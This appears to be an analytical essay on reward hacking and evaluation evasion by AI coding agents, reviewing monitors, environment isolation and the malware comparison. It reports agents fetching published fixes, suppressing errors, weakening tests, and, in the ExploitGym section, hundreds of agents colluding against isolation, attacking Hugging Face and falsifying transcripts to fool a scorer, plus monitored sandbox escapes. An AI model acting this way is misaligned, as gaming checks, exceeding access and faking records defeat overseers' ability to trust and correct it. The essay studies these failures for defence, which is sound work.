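Zhang and colleagues give a fuller chronology for a different problem, in which a lenient LLM judge rewarded trajectories full of malformed tool requests. At step 93, one office-task trajectory earned full reward even though the harness had rejected 90 requests over 144 turns. Training collapsed by step 97. The researchers went back to step 70 and added a small penalty for each malformed request, but training deteriorated again by step 146. They then returned to step 130 and shortened the trajectories, but training collapsed at step 187. They restarted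 from step 170 with a rule that ended a trajectory with zero reward at the first malformed request, and training remained stable through step 270.

The last rule was in effect alongside the earlier changes, so it may not account for the whole effect. It is also easier to write than a rule against fetching fixes, because a parser can check exactly whether a request is malformed, while a request for a fix can look like any other download.

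### A success rate that depends on the monitor

The Qwen team tested its updated monitor by comparing a model trained with it to an unmonitored baseline on three repository-repair benchmarks. The table gives the averages. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Set off the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and set off the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
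| Passed without setting off the monitor ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The first three rows all depend on the monitor's verdict. A hack that matches no pattern counts as a clean solution if it passes the tests. The hack rate would therefore have fallen and the clean rate risen whether the model had stopped hacking or had learned to fetch fixes by a route that no pattern matched.

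The patterns may also leave out whole kinds of hack. The examples in *The Verification Horizon* all concern access to the published change. The paper also reports that 30% of a Qwen model's training trajectories contained behaviour tailored to the visible tests. If the patterns don't cover this behaviour, solutions that contain it count as clean when they pass.

However, missed hacks could explain the whole improvement only if there were many of them. If the baseline had no unmatched hacks, about a third of the monitored model's solutions counted as clean would have to be hacks to cancel the 20.31 percentage point rise in the clean rate. The AI reviewer was looking for new hacks among passing trajectories, so it would probably have noticed some of these.

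The total pass rate, which does not depend on the monitor, fell by 7.7 points. If the model had just switched to equally effective hacks, the rate should have stayed near 69%. The fall therefore suggests that the model hacked less, although less effective hacks or harm from the penalty could also have lowered the rate.

The clean rate also exaggerates how much better the model became at solving problems, because a flagged success counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task honestly. Among unflagged trajectories, about 65% passed in the baseline and 61% in the monitored model, so the clean rate rose because many more trajectories were unflagged. The baseline's unflagged tasks may have been easier, though, since it may have fetched fixes mainly for harder ones.

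A better test would run both finished models in an environment that blocks access to the published fix. If the monitored model's clean solutions were honest, it should still pass about 60% of the tasks, apart from any that need the network. Comparing its results with the baseline's would show whether training with the monitor had improved the model's honest ability.

Reviewing a random sample of the solutions marked clean would take less work. If a third of them were hacks, a sample of 12 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% were hacks, reviewers would need to read about 300 and find none. The reviewers should not be the people or models that supplied the patterns, because they might miss the same kinds of hack again.

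### Removing the opportunity

Developers can instead make the fix inaccessible to the agent. They then don't need to recognise every request for it, because no version of the request can lead to a reward.

He et al. disabled Git, hid the folder containing the repository's history and blocked all network connections except those to approved services. These measures address all four routes they had observed. Zhang et al. removed the leaked copies and histories, and isolated and restored the test files so that an agent's edits could not affect its score.

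Xiaomi's preparation was more extensive. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the team cut off the network and deleted later commits, build logs, leftover patches and any caches that might contain the answer. The team then had a separate "hack agent" search each environment for remaining leaks. The agent found many routes that the team had not seen during training. The team closed them and reran the agent until it found no successful hack in any environment.

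A more capable model might still find a route that the hack agent missed, so the team kept auditing trajectories during training. A grading agent set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training for both models, but this figure, like Qwen's hack rate, excludes hacks that the grading agent missed.

The earlier analysis in *The Verification Horizon* suggests that closing a route removes its advantage. The team had deleted later commits from these repositories. Agents searched the history in 21.11% of trajectories, and 56.55% of those passed, compared with 59.99% of all trajectories. Agents retrieved a copy of the solution in 4.32% of trajectories, and 72.34% of those passed. If agents retrieve solutions mainly on hard tasks, that pass rate understates how much retrieval helps them. The count of history searches also includes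 commands that engineers use routinely.

Isolation makes some honest work harder. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* rejects a complete network ban because agents need to install packages and read documentation. By June, the team was disabling the network only for tasks that did not need it. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, also kept the network on so that agents could install packages. They disabled two Git commands that display history, but agents could still cheat through the packages they installed.

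Disabling Git also prevents the honest uses of commit history that caused many of FrogNano's false alarms. Xiaomi's approach allows them because it keeps every commit up to the start of the task. It also keeps the third-party packages needed to rebuild a project offline, though preparing thousands of environments this way takes much more work than writing a rule.

Agents can still learn a lot under tight restrictions. The model that He and colleagues trained without Git or open network access improved from 41.8% to 56.4% on a standard repository-repair benchmark. But an agent trained this way gets no practice using the wider network honestly, which many users will expect it to do.

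Isolation also doesn't prevent hacks that don't involve fetching anything. When Xiaomi trained a model without the grading agent, it increasingly suppressed errors, weakened validation or changed the configuration to suit the evaluation. These changes can make a test more likely to pass even when the model can't obtain the fix.

### Scale, comparison runs and disclosure

These reports cover far more training than most controlled experiments. Xiaomi's models made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks per step, or about 25,000 attempts. Four steps contained as many attempts as an entire run by Wong and colleagues. Thirty steps would contain about 750,000 attempts, roughly two thirds of them on coding tasks. A hack that initially appeared in one coding attempt in a million would have about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in those steps, compared with 10% in one of Wong and colleagues' runs.

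The reports give much weaker evidence about cause and effect. None compares a fixed set of rules with one that developers keep updating, so they can't show how much the updates helped. The Qwen team compared training with and without its monitor, but it reports only one result for each, and Zhou and Tao's runs showed that results can vary widely with the random seed alone.

Other teams introduced several safeguards at once, so it is hard to tell which were necessary. Zhang and colleagues report the hacking rate in an early run, before they closed the leaks, but not the rate afterwards.

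Developers also choose what to publish about their own models. A company announcing a model has more reason to describe a loophole it has closed than one that remains open. These reports are therefore good evidence that particular hacks occur in large runs, but poor evidence of how often developers fail to stop them.

The two Qwen reports also show why one successful inspection is not enough to establish that hacking has stopped. The first said that a rule had effectively eliminated the hacking. The second reported that an unmonitored model set off the newer monitor in 38% of benchmark runs. That figure does not show that the rule failed, because the model was different and the second report doesn't say whether the old rule was in use. But the team concluded that cleaning the environments beforehand was not enough by itself.

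### How often current models look for the fix

Cursor's audit classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs as having retrieved a known solution. If the audited runs succeeded as often as those on Cursor's standard harness, about 57% of all runs both succeeded and retrieved a known solution. Yet the stricter harness reduced the score by only about nine points.

The Qwen results are similar, with flagged successes falling by 28 points and total successes by fewer than eight. Total successes may have fallen less because models often fetch fixes for problems they could have solved themselves, or because some routes remained open under the stricter conditions.

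Gui's November 2026 experiment measures attempts to retrieve a published fix, not successful retrievals, because the sandbox contained no such fix. Nine models worked on each task three times, and some recognised that they were in a sandboxed benchmark but searched anyway. Because Gui chose difficult tasks, the results don't show how often the models would search in ordinary use.

Gui argues that models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible because the developers' reports describe training runs in which models earned rewards by using such leaks. But Gui only tested finished models, so the experiment can't establish where the behaviour came from.

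Gui did not count it as cheating when a model reproduced a fix from memory. Cutting off the network can't stop a model from recalling a fix it saw during earlier training, so a test on isolated copies of old public tasks may still overstate how well the model solves new problems.

If a private project has no published fix, an agent can't find one, but searching for it may still cause harm. Whole-disk searches like those Gui observed could reach personal files, other repositories and login credentials on a developer's computer.

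## How far the comparison with malware holds

Some developers now update their detection rules much as antivirus companies update signatures, but an agent's hacks do not come about in the same way as a virus. Aonzo and colleagues make the strongest published case for applying the lessons of malware to AI agents. They don't claim that agents are malware. They use "evasion" for any tendency to behave differently under evaluation that makes the evaluation unrepresentative, whatever the motive, and they consider it plausible when three conditions hold:

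1. The agent works over several steps.
2. It can use tools to examine its surroundings.
3. Training, or the choice of which model to release, favours agents that appear safe.

Coding agents meet the first two conditions by design. Recognising a test also requires very little information, because the answer is only yes or no and a neural network can combine many weak clues. Suppose tests and real tasks are equally common, and ten independent features are each twice as common in tests. A run with all ten is then 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely to be a test as a real task. Aonzo and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to misbehave only when the prompt stated a certain year, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Aonzo and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment shows such behaviour is possible, not inevitable.

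Their conditions describe an agent that recognises an evaluation, as some malware recognises a sandbox. Evading a fixed rule requires less capability. Wong and colleagues trained a model on programming problems, and its hacks became harder for an LLM judge to detect even though it wrote its code without reasoning or exploring its surroundings. For syntactic detectors, how far the comparison holds therefore depends mainly on the third condition and on how much pressure the detector's verdicts create.

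### Evasion without an author

Malware authors try to escape scanners and can plan how to do it, whereas training can only reinforce what a model already produces. Suppose an evasion needs two changes that are useless separately, and each appears independently in one attempt in 1,000. Both would appear together in about one attempt in a million, so a run of 100,000 attempts would probably never produce the combination. A malware author who understood the detector would make both changes deliberately. The absence of planning in training makes complicated evasion less likely, but it hardly affects simple changes such as leaving out comments.

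An agent can also get the full reward honestly when it can solve the task, whereas a ransomware author can't earn the same money by writing a harmless version of the program. This makes evasion less likely on tasks the agent can solve, but not on impossible ones.

It is often unclear whether current models intend to cheat. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined its own cybersecurity tests for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. It found that every model it analysed attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating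 and then took it anyway. *Why do models task game* raises two other innocent explanations, that the model is following a crude habit or is mistakenly trying to do what the user wanted.

A rule that matches the action gives the same result in all these cases. Intent matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. A model that misunderstood the task may stop once the instructions are clearer, while one pursuing a high score may look for a way to get it that the rule doesn't cover.

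### What an agent can learn about a detector

Malware authors can test a program against scanners and change it before release. Public services such as VirusTotal make this easy. *BypassGym* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents evade security software, lists two research systems that use VirusTotal's verdicts to evaluate malware written or altered by AI.

An agent rarely has access to such a service. It learns about a detector mainly through penalties or refused commands, so it is much less likely to evade a detector that developers use only for audits.

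But developers do act on audits. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that accepting or rejecting finished models is still much safer than training against the detector. Suppose half of all training runs would produce a model that hacks, and an audit passes 10% of those models and 95% of honest ones. If the developer repeats the same training until a model passes, the chance that the accepted model hacks is

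(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 9.5%.

No model had a chance to adapt to the audit. But the method works only if training produces honest models reasonably often. If 99% of training runs produced hackers, 91% of the models that passed the same audit would be hackers.

MacDermott also calls training against such a detector "doomed", but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, heavy penalties suppressed nearly all cheating without making the monitors less accurate, although the runs were short. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that developers should train on some measures and hold others in reserve.

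The calculation assumes that the developer repeats the same training, but a developer who reads an unfavourable audit will usually change something. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how this can restore the pressure when developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new evaluations, then improve the model's results on them. Over several rounds, this can favour misbehaviour that is harder to catch. The pressure is weaker than that from a penalty, because a developer may audit dozens of models, while a single training run can produce 100,000 verdicts.

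Models also reason about how they will be graded. The OpenAI researchers studied part of the training of o3, an earlier reasoning model, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs containing a remark that the model might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though training included no such tests. Reasoning about rewards and oversight in general also increased, including on difficult engineering tasks. One run included speculation that the environment might score the model on the "presence of certain keywords", which would make the grader a syntactic detector.

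This makes evasion more likely if the model's guesses are good and it acts on them. However, successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this part of training. In one alignment test, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but did not change significantly overall, even as the model reasoned more about what the environment would reward.

### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents went well beyond speculation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular software vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from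 one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the vulnerability. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would read each agent's transcript and reject any flag obtained this way. Many therefore spent days looking for ways to falsify the record or interfere with the scoring. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have succeeded by submitting the flags.

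Merely believing that a detector existed discouraged agents from using the simplest hack and led them to more elaborate ones. During the incident, they worked this out from a public document and did not need to learn it from penalties. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that capable agents learn about detectors only through penalties.

The agents also found a partial substitute for the malware author's test service, though it would have been no use to an isolated agent. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that the others could learn from the result. Some set up automated processes to send the group information about the scorer after they themselves had submitted their work and stopped running.

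Eventually, the agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All the cases it found were small tests, though it may have missed more sophisticated ones. In March, Aonzo and colleagues had noted that some malware attacks the virtual machine it runs on, and had called it an open question whether agents could manipulate their evaluations in a similar way. These agents did so by altering their transcripts. A syntactic detector reading the altered transcripts would have checked commands that never ran, although the steps that set up the substitution remained visible.

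The agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why, but suggests the agents may have learned that scorers ignore reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, the agents tried to falsify the evidence they associated with reward and left the rest alone, which would be a good argument for keeping some detectors out of training. But they may instead have taken the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of how scorers work.

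The 7% figure is weak evidence about agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied only those that joined the message board, many of which had impossible tasks. The main model was an unusually persistent one that OpenAI used internally. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In the cases METR saw, the agents that discussed falsifying transcripts were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

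### What the developer controls

An AI developer controls the agent's training and most of its environment, whereas an antivirus company controls neither the malware author nor the victim's computer. The developer can therefore close a loophole, keep a detector out of the reward, or retrain a model that turns out to hack. It can also inspect the model's activations and read its reasoning, while an antivirus company can't read the malware author's notes. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors that read an agent's reasoning outperform those that see only its actions. These powers make lasting evasion less likely if developers use them.

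Some of these properties may be getting weaker. In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews, described how behaviour, written reasoning and internal activations could each become less informative. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) announced test results on several of the properties. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

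According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models in the test was about six minutes. A monitor of written reasoning has less to read when a model can do this much work without writing it down.

AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs where it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. The result measures ability rather than inclination, because AISI requested the escapes and tested a pre-release version with its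 safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

In 96% of runs in another AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. A model can think about being tested without behaving differently, so these findings alone don't show evasion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's audit linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic published little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

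In the tentative experiment by peralice, adding one line about measuring behaviour removed most of Fable 5.2's cheating in an environment with a planted shortcut. In most of peralice's other planted environments, the model cheated in almost no runs, but it did cheat on a task from an ordinary benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. This is only one task, but if the pattern is general, a developer who relied on planted shortcuts would overestimate the model's honesty. Malware can similarly look harmless in a sandbox, so the comparison is closer here than it is for syntactic evasion.

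Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the harness and reporting the worst result. For peralice's environment, that would be the 34% cheating rate without the added line, not the 7% with it. They also suggest repeating audits at unpredictable times after release and treating repeated checks of the system or its tools as a warning sign. The last suggestion would be hard to turn into a rule for coding agents, which routinely inspect their surroundings as they work.

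### The case for fixed rules

Malware comes from many authors who work separately, while all copies of an agent share the same weights. If a model learns a particular hack, it may repeat it in nearly the same form across thousands of trajectories, so a rule written from one example can find many of the others. A developer that keeps its trajectories can also apply a new rule to old ones, whereas an antivirus company has no record of everything that ran on its customers' computers.

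Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an inexpensive filter can reduce the number of transcripts a model has to review. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations that were connected to the internet by mistake. An earlier search by Anthropic, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some that had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of such access, including web addresses and public IP addresses. This left 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to review.

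The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is consistent with a recall as low as 47%, so the first stage may still have missed some incidents. But an agent that contacts an outside system will often leave an address in the record, so an address is a better sign of this behaviour than most commands are of reward hacking.

A rule also gives the same verdict on the same trajectory a year later, so a developer can compare models without wondering whether the detector has changed. Persuasive explanations that can sway an LLM judge don't affect a parser. And a simple rule takes so little computation that a developer can apply it to every session in ordinary use, where an agent has less reason to think it is being tested.

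A rule still finds only the hacks it describes, and AISI found that methods of cheating varied widely between models. Some models searched the internet for solutions, some attacked systems outside the task, and some probed the evaluation software for the answer. Models often used several methods across an evaluation, and sometimes more than one in a single trajectory. Rules written from one model's trajectories may therefore miss much of the next model's cheating, even if that model was never trained to evade them.
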